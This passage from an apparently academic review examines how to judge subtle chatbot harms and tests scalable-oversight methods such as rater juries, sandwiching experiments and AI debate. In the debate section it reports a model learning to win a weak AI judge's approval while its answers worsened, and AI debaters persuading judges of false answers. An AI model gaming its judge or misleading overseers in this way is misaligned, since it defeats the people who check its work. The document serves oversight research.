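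The main difficulty is that serious outcomes are rare and have many causes. Suppose that 1 per cent of users would break off contact with a relative during a trial, and that an over-agreeable chatbot raises this to 1.5 per cent. The trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial had less than a tenth as many people in all. A trial also compares groups, so it cannot show whether a particular reply did any damage.

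Kim and colleagues also object that some harm occurs as soon as a person reads a reply, so later reports come too late. An overlong, confusing answer strains a reader with dyslexia even if she expected it, and pity can hurt someone who already knows not to trust the chatbot.

Researchers who measure a chatbot's effects still need a standard for deciding which effects are harmful. If a woman leaves her husband after talking to a chatbot, a researcher may be able to show that the chatbot influenced her. Whether that influence was harmful or beneficial depends on what the marriage was like, and perhaps on who is judging.

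These objections count against waiting for outcomes before judging each reply, but researchers can still run trials on types of reply and use the results to check whether raters are looking for the right things. They can also measure immediate harm by questioning people right after they read a reply. Outcome studies are most useful for harms that neither the user nor a rater can see in a single conversation, such as dependence on a chatbot or growing isolation.

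### A panel that discusses the case

Raters usually work alone, and the researcher then counts their votes. Fazelpour and Fleisher object that this wastes what the raters know. In their example, one rater notices that somebody could combine a chatbot's answer with other data to identify a person. Her colleagues have never heard of this kind of attack and pass the answer. In a vote she would be an outlier, but in a discussion she could explain the danger and persuade them. Disagreement also makes people look for evidence and examine each other's reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite research in which groups that disagreed did better on a logic puzzle.

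In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), Chen and Zhang tested a modest form of deliberation. Raters marked a range of acceptable toxicity scores for each of 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. A wide range meant the rater was unsure, while narrow ranges at different points on the scale meant raters were confident but disagreed. Other paid workers met online in groups of two or three to discuss the comments and proposed a guideline for each one to prevent similar disagreements. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions and gave the task to new raters.

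Among raters who saw the guidelines, disagreement fell by 11.2 per cent on the five most disputed of the 50 comments. Some fall was likely anyway, because unusually high scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. However, raters who saw the preceding comment instead did not disagree significantly less on the same five. Across all 50 comments, the guidelines had no significant effect.

The guidelines suggest why. One read, "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic." Raters who disagree about whether a remark is condescending will still disagree after reading it. The workers in the discussion may have understood each other, but their reasons did not fit into a sentence. Chen and Zhang also note that they used a simple form of discussion, which an expert facilitator might improve.

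A panel can agree because its quieter members give up. This is especially likely if the affected people are outnumbered or have lower status than the professionals. The organiser can reduce the risk by recording each person's verdict before the discussion and publishing dissenting opinions afterwards. If the affected members all change their minds in the same direction, others can then read their reasons and decide whether they are convincing.

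Discussion takes far more time than a vote, so it makes sense to reserve it for cases that will serve as precedents. For example, a panel might decide how a chatbot should respond when a disabled user calls herself a "cripple", and raters could then apply that decision to thousands of similar conversations.

### The full spread of views

If 60 per cent of raters call a post harmful and 40 per cent do not, a majority label of "harmful" hides the minority. A researcher can keep both figures instead. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is evidence that should make people less confident in a system trained on those posts. Majority labels can also make a system look much better than it is. Gordon and colleagues cite a test of toxicity classifiers in which a perfect score was 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.73 when the researchers accounted for the views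 that the majority label had left out.

But a platform has to leave a post up or take it down, and a developer has to reward a reply or discourage it. As Gordon and colleagues argue, a percentage does not settle such decisions, because it shows how many people object but not who they are. If the 40 per cent who object to a joke about wheelchairs include nearly all the wheelchair users, that seems to matter more than the exact size of the minority.

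The spread of views also depends on who the raters are. Arhin and colleagues examined one collection of posts in which 80 per cent of the raters were White. Recording every rating in such a collection preserves the minority's opinions but does not give them more weight.

Whose judgement should count is a problem only when someone has to act on the ratings. A researcher can store every rating with some information about the rater, and let whoever makes the decision choose how to combine them. This is attractive for jokes, pity and reclaimed slurs, where people who understand a remark still disagree about it. The stored ratings can also help test an oversight method, since a researcher can ask a rater to estimate what share of a group would object and compare her estimate with the real share.

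### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues developed jury learning as a way to get from many conflicting ratings to a decision. It has three steps.

First, a model learns from a set of rated comments to predict how each rater would judge a new one. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people, with 17,280 raters in total. Their model works rather like a film recommendation service. It combines numerical descriptions of the comment, the individual rater and the groups the rater belongs to. People's ratings therefore help to predict those of others with similar backgrounds, but the model can still learn that someone differs from the rest of her group.

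Next, the person in charge chooses the jury's composition. She might give six of twelve seats to women, or four seats to members of whichever group a comment mentions. The system fills each seat with a randomly chosen rater who fits the description.

Finally, the system predicts each juror's rating and takes the average. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and uses the median of their averages as the verdict. If 85 per cent of the juries would call a comment toxic, the verdict depends little on which individuals the system picked.

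Suppose someone posts a photograph of a man in a wheelchair at his desk, captioned "He turns up every day. What's your excuse?" On a scale from 0 to 4, the model predicts an average rating of 1 from non-disabled raters, 2 from people with other disabilities and 3 from wheelchair users (these ratings are invented). The platform removes posts with an average rating of 2 or more.

| Non-disabled jurors | Jurors with other disabilities | Wheelchair users | Average | Verdict |
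|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | stays up |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 | stays up |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2.17 | comes down |

Each person's rating of the post is the same in every row, and only the makeup of the jury changes. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. For the jury in the middle row, replacing two non-disabled jurors with wheelchair users would raise the average to 2.08, and the post would be removed.

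Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original ratings would have implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. These juries reversed the verdict on 14 per cent of the comments. The choice of jury can therefore change the verdict, but the study doesn't show that the new verdicts were better, since there was no independent standard to compare them with.

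The jurors are also only predictions of what real people would say. On a five-point scale, the predictions for individuals were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that ignored differences between raters. Averaging over many jurors does not remove the error if the model misjudges a whole group in the same direction. This is more likely for a small group with few ratings to learn from.

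Fleisig and colleagues point out another weakness of jury learning: the person who composes the jury may not realise whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors who agree with her. They propose a model that identifies the target automatically. Either way, someone still has to decide whose judgement should count. Jury learning requires them to decide openly, whereas the result of a majority vote depends on who happened to sign up as a rater.

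### Combining the sources

The six candidates are better at different parts of the judgement, so an overseer could divide the work between them. The arrangement below is a synthesis of parts that have only been tried separately.

In one of Kim and colleagues' prompts, a person who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. The chatbot provides a long and accurate one.

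People who have had agoraphobia would judge what the reply means to someone in that position. They might find the list frightening, or they might be more insulted if the chatbot refused to answer and recommended a therapist. The overseer would record how many gave each answer and why, without reducing this to a majority verdict.

Clinicians would then estimate the likely consequences. They might expect the list to make the user avoid going out, and explain how. Their prediction would have to be specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that people who receive such lists will leave home less often in the following month.

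An outcome study could test some of these predictions by comparing long lists with shorter replies that also offer practical help, with safeguards for the participants. It would also check for immediate distress, which a measurement after a month would miss. If the clinicians' predictions repeatedly failed, the overseer would give them less weight.

After that, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. An adult has some right to a direct answer, even if it may make her more anxious. Neither the clinicians nor the outcome study can determine how much this right should count. An accountable body would set the threshold, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Affected people should have seats on it, so that they help make the decisions as well as supply evidence for them. A developer's own safety team would be a poor choice, because the company gains from replies that users enjoy.

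This arrangement would let researchers score a generalist's reading of the reply, her prediction and her use of the threshold separately. They could compare her reading with that of the affected raters, and her prediction with the outcome study or, if there isn't one, with the clinicians' estimate. They could also check whether she had applied the published threshold correctly. If an AI assistant improved her reading but left her verdict unchanged, they could find out whether she had made a poor prediction or disagreed with the threshold.

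It would also be slow and expensive, so developers could use it only for a sample of cases. The sources will sometimes conflict. For example, clinicians may advise against a reply that most people with agoraphobia say they want. The accountable body can decide what the chatbot should do in such cases, because the chatbot has to do something. A researcher testing an oversight method doesn't have to settle them, and could report them separately instead of marking a generalist wrong for siding with one group.

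## Does a sandwiching experiment work for social harm?

Once researchers have a reference judgement, they can run a sandwiching experiment to test whether AI help brings generalists closer to it. Nobody appears to have published one on social harm. Experiments on factual questions have had mixed results, and the most encouraging one probably succeeded partly because of what the participants already knew. An experiment on harm would also need a reliable gap between generalists and experts, which existing studies of emotional support and ableist speech have not yet shown.

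### Cotra's proposal

Cotra described sandwiching in a 2021 post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, seemed to contain more medical knowledge than most people on Reddit have, but it tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people who understand less than a model can get its best advice, and how they can tell when they have it.

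She was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, which have no simple automatic test of success, unlike the game of Go, where a program can learn from its wins and losses. In one of her examples, expert programmers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to train it equally well. In another, people who know only English or only French try to match the translations that bilingual people would get from a model. She suggested four ways to help the less capable group: using models to explain technical terms or summarise papers, splitting a problem among many people, having the model explain itself in simpler terms, and training the workers better while finding ways to separate their good judgements from their mistakes.

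In a reply to a reader of her post, Cotra agreed that the experts should not contribute anything to the training, not even data. The aim is a method that people can still trust when there are no experts to ask.

Subtle social harm fits her description of a fuzzy task, although none of her examples involve it. She treated stopping models from using racist slurs as a separate kind of work, which she valued but found somewhat less exciting. Another reader doubted that practice on medical advice would prepare researchers for moral questions, because people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice.

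### The first experiment

Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest kind of help, letting people chat with the model. One group answered four-option questions from school, university and professional exams. The other had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time, while the model had the full text. Each group had five people, who answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

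| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, to request quotations they could check against the story, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. They found the model less helpful with interpretive questions, such as what a story's message was, because it was more likely to make things up. Working out what "even though" implies about blind people also takes interpretation, so a model may also be somewhat less helpful in a test on harm. But the model in this experiment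 dates from 2022, and later ones interpret text far better.

The human scores come from four people in each group. Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth because the design requires people who lack the relevant knowledge, and that person scored 84 per cent on the exam questions, or 89 per cent on the reading, without help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. People supervising a model on an open question would not get this feedback. Even with it, participants were often overconfident. Their combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right.

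### What the participants already knew

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. A second dataset from the same team showed the same pattern. If careful cross-examination had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to lead to more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. The pattern did not appear in the reading task, and it does not prove this explanation, because harder questions also lead to longer conversations.

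A simple calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 43 per cent of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Alone, she scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 = 0.57

If she accepts the model's answer whenever she would have guessed, and the model is right 57 per cent of the time, she scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

These are almost exactly the scores Bowman and colleagues reported. The match is partly luck, because the calculation assumes the model does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, but people and models tend to do well on the same questions. Still, the calculation shows that a team can beat both its members without anyone catching a mistake. The benefit shrinks as models improve. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, her knowledge would add only about two points.

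Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects most people know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options, and the model's own answer was right three times out of four.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting everything the model said. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, but the averages imply that they missed the right answer on about 100 questions that the model got right. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others, which was not a reliable difference, but they did better on the questions that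 the model got wrong.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer to each and then searching the internet for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions of what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73 per cent and the group without them scored 74 per cent. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 per cent would point a non-expert in a useful direction. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Ten other people did the research without any AI help and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them scored about 90 per cent, higher than any of the 106.

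The published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026) says that its results apply only to these simple forms of help and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. Its comparison with accepting every answer is useful for harm too, because if generalists with an AI assistant judge harm no better than the assistant does alone, their own judgement has added nothing.

### What raters know about harm

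People usually know when a question about contract law is beyond them, but a generalist who reads the compliment about a blind person's fashion sense may feel no doubt at all. If the assistant comments only when she asks, she won't ask about this remark, and the assistant will help least with the harmful remarks she is most sure are harmless. An experimenter should therefore show the assistant's comments on every item, or at least on a random sample that includes items the rater was sure about.

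Affected raters complicate the design because they may have knowledge the model lacks. A wheelchair user may know from experience what strangers tend to mean by a phrase, while the model was trained on far more text about how such remarks affect people in general. One of Cotra's readers compared sandwiching to drawing up a contract, which requires combining a lawyer's knowledge of the law with a business owner's knowledge of what she wants. The reader thought people had struggled for centuries to combine the two.

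An affected rater who relies on her experience where she has it, and on the model elsewhere, might do better than she or the model would alone, like the participant in the calculation. The advantage might also last longer than it does with exam questions, because a model trained on every textbook can still misinterpret how a particular community uses a word. But a better result would show that her experience and the model's training cover different things, not that she can tell when the model is wrong about something she doesn't know. It also wouldn't show that a generalist could do the same, so an experimenter should report results for affected raters and generalists separately.

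Raters who have not been exposed to the harm may be hard to find. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), a study of how past decisions can guide new ones, planned to group raters of toxic comments by whether they often saw such content and whether they had been targeted with it. The researchers struggled to recruit people who had neither seen it often nor been targeted, so they left that group out. For online abuse, the generalists in a sandwiching experiment may therefore have to be people who have often seen it but have not been targeted. Selecting them by background before the test would be better than dropping high scorers afterwards, which makes unaided raters look worse than they are.

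### Conditions for a test on harm

Researchers still apply sandwiching mainly to tasks with a fixed target. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used it for website design. Non-experts, most of them simulated by a language model, answered simple questions about what they wanted. The researchers then scored the resulting plan by the share of requirements it met from a hidden document. Plans written by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55 per cent with this method, compared with 36 per cent after ordinary conversation. The nearest practical work on harm, such as *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), proposes that language models decide the clear cases and help raters think through the rest.

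A sandwiching experiment on harm needs a model that detects the harm better than generalists do, since otherwise its advice is as likely to mislead them as to help. It also needs a reference judgement that is better than the model's, or some of the model's correct objections will count as mistakes. The gap between generalists and experts must also be larger than the experts' disagreement with one another, or choosing a different expert could make the gap disappear.

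*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of safety checks for mental-health chatbots, shows how much the choice of expert can matter. On one check, an AI judge missed 2 of 13 cases (15.4 per cent) according to the study's main labels, but 1 of 18 (5.6 per cent) according to a second rater's. These are very few cases, but an experimenter who reported a ten-point improvement from AI assistance would have to rule out the choice of expert as the cause. In the pilot, all the disagreements on this check came from two questions of definition, which one of the clinicians later settled in writing. Settling definitions before the experiment could therefore remove some of the disagreement with little effort.

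For emotional support, the AI judges in Chi and colleagues' study agreed with the experts about endorsement more than the generalists did, so a model may be able to help raters. But the two experts agreed with each other only weakly, so there is no clear gap between generalists and experts for a model to close, and no good evidence that the experts' judgement is better than the model's. Soothing would be easier to test, though it is not the behaviour that worries people. The experts agreed well with each other about it, the AI judges agreed with them less, and the generalists agreed with them least.

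The AI judges also worked from a scoring guide that Chi and colleagues wrote with a clinical psychologist. A sandwiching experiment would forbid the guide, because under Bowman and colleagues' rules the non-experts may use no expert input, including anything the experts have already written. We therefore don't know whether a model could point out endorsement to a generalist without the guide. A developer may be happy to use such a guide in practice, but an experiment that includes it tests whether AI can pass on expert advice rather than whether people can manage without experts.

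For ableist speech, the average scores are more promising. Phutane and colleagues' disabled raters scored the ableist comments 4.9 points higher for ableism than the harmless ones. The difference was 3.9 points for non-disabled raters, 4.6 for Claude and 5.1 for GPT-4, so both models separated the two sets of comments better than non-disabled raters did. GPT-4 also did slightly better than disabled raters, but this doesn't show that the reference is no better than the model, because averages hide particular mistakes. For example, Claude gave a high ableism score to a comment that explained why a word is a slur, and disabled raters could have corrected that score.

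It is less clear whether disabled raters differ more from non-disabled raters than from each other. Phutane and colleagues' data would allow a rough check. For 200 comments, they collected 1,300 ableism ratings from disabled people, or six or seven per comment, and about three per comment from non-disabled people. Someone could split the disabled raters at random into two panels, use one as the reference and see whether the other comes closer to it than the non-disabled raters do. With about three raters per comment in each group, the comparison would be fair but noisy. A new study should recruit more raters for each comment and match them to the disability the comment mentions.

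### How much of the gap does assistance close?

A natural way to score a sandwiching experiment is the share of the gap between unaided raters and experts that the assistance closes:

gap recovered = (assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants with the model recovered 55 per cent of the gap on exam questions and 63 per cent on timed reading. The exam figure is uncertain because the expert score of 90 per cent is an estimate of what a committee of experts might achieve, not a measured result. The model's best answers without human involvement would have recovered 26 and 41 per cent, so the participants contributed only part of the improvement.

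For harm, a single score of this kind can be badly misleading. Suppose a generalist judges 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 are harmful. Alone, she has the same sensitivity and specificity as the majority of Chi and colleagues' generalists, 60 and 86 per cent. With an AI assistant, her sensitivity rises to 75 per cent and her specificity falls to 70 per cent. An expert's sensitivity is 90 per cent. The gap recovered in sensitivity is

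(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5

The assistant has closed half the gap, which sounds like a success. The table shows what happens to the replies.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 60 | 75 |
| Harmful replies missed | 40 | 25 |
| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 126 | 270 |
| Harmless replies passed | 774 | 630 |

She catches 15 more harms and raises 144 more false alarms, nearly ten for every extra harm. Her accuracy falls from 83 to 71 per cent. This could still be worthwhile if the harmful replies encouraged suicide, because a false alarm might take only a few minutes of a second rater's time. If the harm were mild condescension, a developer who trained on her verdicts would mostly teach the chatbot to avoid harmless replies. The number of false alarms for each extra catch also rises when harm is rarer. If only 10 in 1,000 replies were harmful, the assistant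 would add one or two catches and about 158 false alarms.

The assistant may not have taught her anything. She could have caught more harms alone by flagging replies that made her only slightly uneasy. In the standard model of such decisions, a rater's suspicion of harmful and harmless replies follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and she flags anything above a threshold. If she lowered her threshold until she caught 75 per cent of the harms, her specificity would be about 74.5 per cent, higher than with the assistant. An experimenter should therefore include a group who get no AI help but are asked to be more suspicious. The assistant has improved raters' judgement only if those who use it catch more harm than this group at the same rate of false alarms.

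The expert's 90 per cent also needs care, because it has to come from a panel that does not include her. If a different panel had put her sensitivity at 75 per cent and left the generalist's scores unchanged, the same assistant would have recovered the whole gap. When the gap between expert and generalist is small, an ordinary change of panel can move the result from mediocre to perfect.

### Marking where the harm is

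A rater's sensitivity rises when she flags a harmful reply, even if she objects to the wrong thing. She might flag the chatbot's reply about the birthday dinner only because it concerns a family quarrel, without noticing that it takes the sister's motive for granted. To check whether she noticed the actual fault, an experimenter needs test replies in which experts have marked it.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five such collections for factual questions. Three cover mathematics, science and programming, a fourth consists of medical exam questions, and the last mixes law, surgery and Lojban. Each contains long answers with expert notes on what, if anything, is wrong with them. The person or model being tested has to say whether an answer is flawed and then identify the flaw. Performance on these two tasks can differ. A single clinician judged 58 per cent of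 the medical answers correctly, but found the same flaw as the reference expert in only 34 per cent of the flawed ones.

The collections also handle disagreement sensibly. In the surgery and Lojban material, two experts read every sentence. A sentence counts as flawed if both objected, correct if neither did and ambiguous if only one did. Of the 2,383 sentences about surgery, 598 were flawed, 1,306 correct and 479 ambiguous. For the 319 medical exam questions, two clinicians gave their own answers, and on 97 questions neither chose the official answer. The researchers left those 97 questions and the ambiguous sentences out of their main results.

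A collection for social harm could copy much of this. Experts would mark the words that treat the sister's motive as settled and explain why that is a problem. *FindTheFlaws* also had specialists rewrite flawed science answers until the errors were subtle enough to fool a non-expert. For social harm, a counsellor could write two equally warm replies to the user, only one of which takes her side against her sister. A rater who flags both is probably reacting to the topic or the tone.

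Leaving out disputed cases would be more damaging, though. Kim and colleagues' disabled raters disagreed on 27 per cent of chatbot replies, and these probably include many of the harms that generalists find hardest to judge. Keeping such cases and reporting them separately would be better.

The instructions given to experts matter too. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician agreed with the model on 69 per cent of the questions before this and 58 per cent afterwards. Experts who hear that a chatbot tends to flatter its users may likewise find more flattery, so the experimenter should not tell them this.

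In medicine, the best AI models now match or outperform a single clinician on these tests. One clinician can therefore no longer serve as the expert in a sandwiching experiment on such questions, though a panel of clinicians might.

### Dividing the question among specialists

Judging some harms requires several kinds of knowledge. A reply to a blind user with obsessive-compulsive disorder might be condescending about her sight and also feed her compulsion, and few experts could judge both. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a method for factual questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the researcher asks a randomly chosen specialist only whether the option in the specialist's field is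 correct.

Most of the replies will be "no", but these are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose there are K options and the system is right on a share A of the questions. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. The specialist has ruled out one of these at random, so the two coincide once in every K − 1 errors. If the system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out in a share q of cases, then

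A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If each question has four options and a system avoids the excluded one 90 per cent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent. Nobody has to know the correct answers, but the estimate needs more ratings. At this level of accuracy, it takes about 386 ratings that each exclude one wrong option to match the precision of 100 that give the correct answer.

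The formula does not work for harm because it assumes that exactly one option is correct, whereas a reply can do two kinds of harm at once, or none. An experimenter could still divide the work, giving blind raters the question about blindness and a clinician the one about the compulsion. But flagging every reply that any of them objects to would add false alarms, as it does with a panel of ordinary raters.

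Dividing a question also helps only if the parts are easier to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most oversight methods assume one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, although experts may still disagree about some parts. Deciding whether a remark is condescending to blind people, for example, may not be much easier than deciding whether it is harmful.

In Zhou and colleagues' website experiment, participants could answer "don't know" if a question was beyond them, or "don't care" if the matter did not concern them. In a test on harm, a generalist who approves the compliment about fashion sense could similarly say whether she sees nothing demeaning in it, or sees the implication but doesn't think it serious enough to flag. The experimenter could then exclude disagreements about the standard from the assistant's score.

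## Does debate correct judges who start out wrong?

A generalist who sees nothing wrong with the compliment about a blind person's fashion sense has already formed an opinion, so a debate can help her only by changing her mind. That may be harder than informing someone who has no opinion. In two experiments, people answered a factual question and then read a debate about it. The debates corrected between a third and a half of their wrong answers. A single AI adviser that argued for the wrong side half the time corrected about as many, but it also talked far more people out of right answers than the debates did.

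### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a set limit, and a person then decides which system gave the most useful true information. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning. After training, a developer can take the first answer and skip the debate.

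"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. The first system suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. The first system then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point, and each system raised its point because it needed it to win.

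A short debate can also settle a question that is too big for the judge to check. Suppose one system says how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the other says the figure is wrong. The first must then say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. They keep halving the range, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check herself.

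Irving and colleagues expected true claims to win because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If Irving and colleagues are right, the best way to win is to be honest, and two well-trained systems might give the same answer. In most experiments, however, researchers make one debater defend a wrong answer to see whether the true answer wins.

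Irving and colleagues first tested their claim on a very simple task, in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about what a pixel showed.

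They also worried about judges who already hold a false belief. The honest debater's reply may depend on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not, so the debate ends at a step she gets wrong. They suggested taking a majority vote of several judges or giving more weight to the better ones.

### Debates about a hidden text

Short debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first experiments with people, in 2022, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with skilled human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. They argued over questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the full story, but the judge could read only the short quotations they showed from it.

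*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. Each debate had three rounds. In each round both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had the advantage of going second. Software marked a quotation as verified if the words appeared in the story. The table gives the percentage of questions that judges got right in each study.

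| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: human debaters, human judges | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan: AI debaters, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan: AI debaters, AI judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Debate made no difference with GPT-4 because GPT-4 was bad at persuading the judge of wrong answers. When arguing for the wrong answer, human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time and GPT-4 only 13 per cent. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive AI debaters made an AI judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

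In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began nearly undecided, giving each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. The results therefore show that debate can inform judges who don't know the answer, but not whether it can correct those who start out wrong.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believes every word scores only 50 per cent. Kenton and colleagues therefore added a stronger baseline, in which the judge answers alone. They tested AI judges on nine sets of questions covering three types of task, and debate beat consultancy on all three types. When the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, most judges also did better with a debate than alone, but better still when they could read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where everyone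 saw the same material, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps if no text is hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second copy criticised it or agreed with it, and a weaker model judged it. Debate worked better than hearing from the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a sandwiching experiment on harm has a requirement much like the first condition, because the model must recognise the harm better than the generalist does.

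Debate may matter more in training than in a single judgement. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge to decide the rewards. Without an opponent, the model learned to win the judge's approval while its answers got worse. Adding an opposing critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. In early trials, however, the critic learned to beat almost every solution, right or wrong, until the researchers limited the length of its comments.

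### Judges with beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose judges who already held beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

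A judge first marked a claim true or false and said how confident she was. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, citing web pages, and she could question either copy after each round. At the end she gave a second verdict. Consultancy worked the same way, except that only one copy argued, for a side chosen at random. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

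| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate but sceptics somewhat more accurate. Among sceptics, debate's final advantage over consultancy was therefore only 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

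The sceptics also began almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so a judge's general outlook poorly predicted whether she was wrong about a particular claim. For example, a strong believer in masks may wrongly reject the claim that cloth masks are less effective. It is more useful to group the sessions by whether the judge's first verdict was right.

Debate corrected judges who started out wrong about as often as consultancy, which uses a single adviser. The published percentages imply that judges were wrong before about 165 of the debates, and that debate corrected about 74 of those verdicts, or 45 per cent. Consultancy corrected about 79 of 173, or 46 per cent. But judges abandoned a right verdict in 15 per cent of cases after a debate, compared with 31 per cent after a consultancy. Debate did better overall because an opponent was there to answer the misleading arguments.

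A developer could correct more of judges' mistakes with a consultant who is always right than with a debate. Consultants who argued for the true verdict changed a mistaken judge's mind 75 per cent of the time, but those who argued for the false verdict changed a correct judge's mind about half the time. Someone who cannot tell whether her consultant is right is better off hearing both sides.

The comparison may favour debate, because all the consultancy sessions came first and the judges had already practised the task. Only 51 of the 68 judges went on to the debates, and Rahman and colleagues selected them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These differences do not explain why the judges improved between the start and end of a debate, but less careful judges might improve less.

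Judges who started out confident were harder to correct. Among those who were at least 70 per cent confident, debate corrected a third of the wrong verdicts and consultancy corrected 42 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance. Among the least confident judges, debate corrected 62 per cent. Generalists who overlook a harm may well be confident in their verdicts too.

### Judges with beliefs about unfamiliar technology

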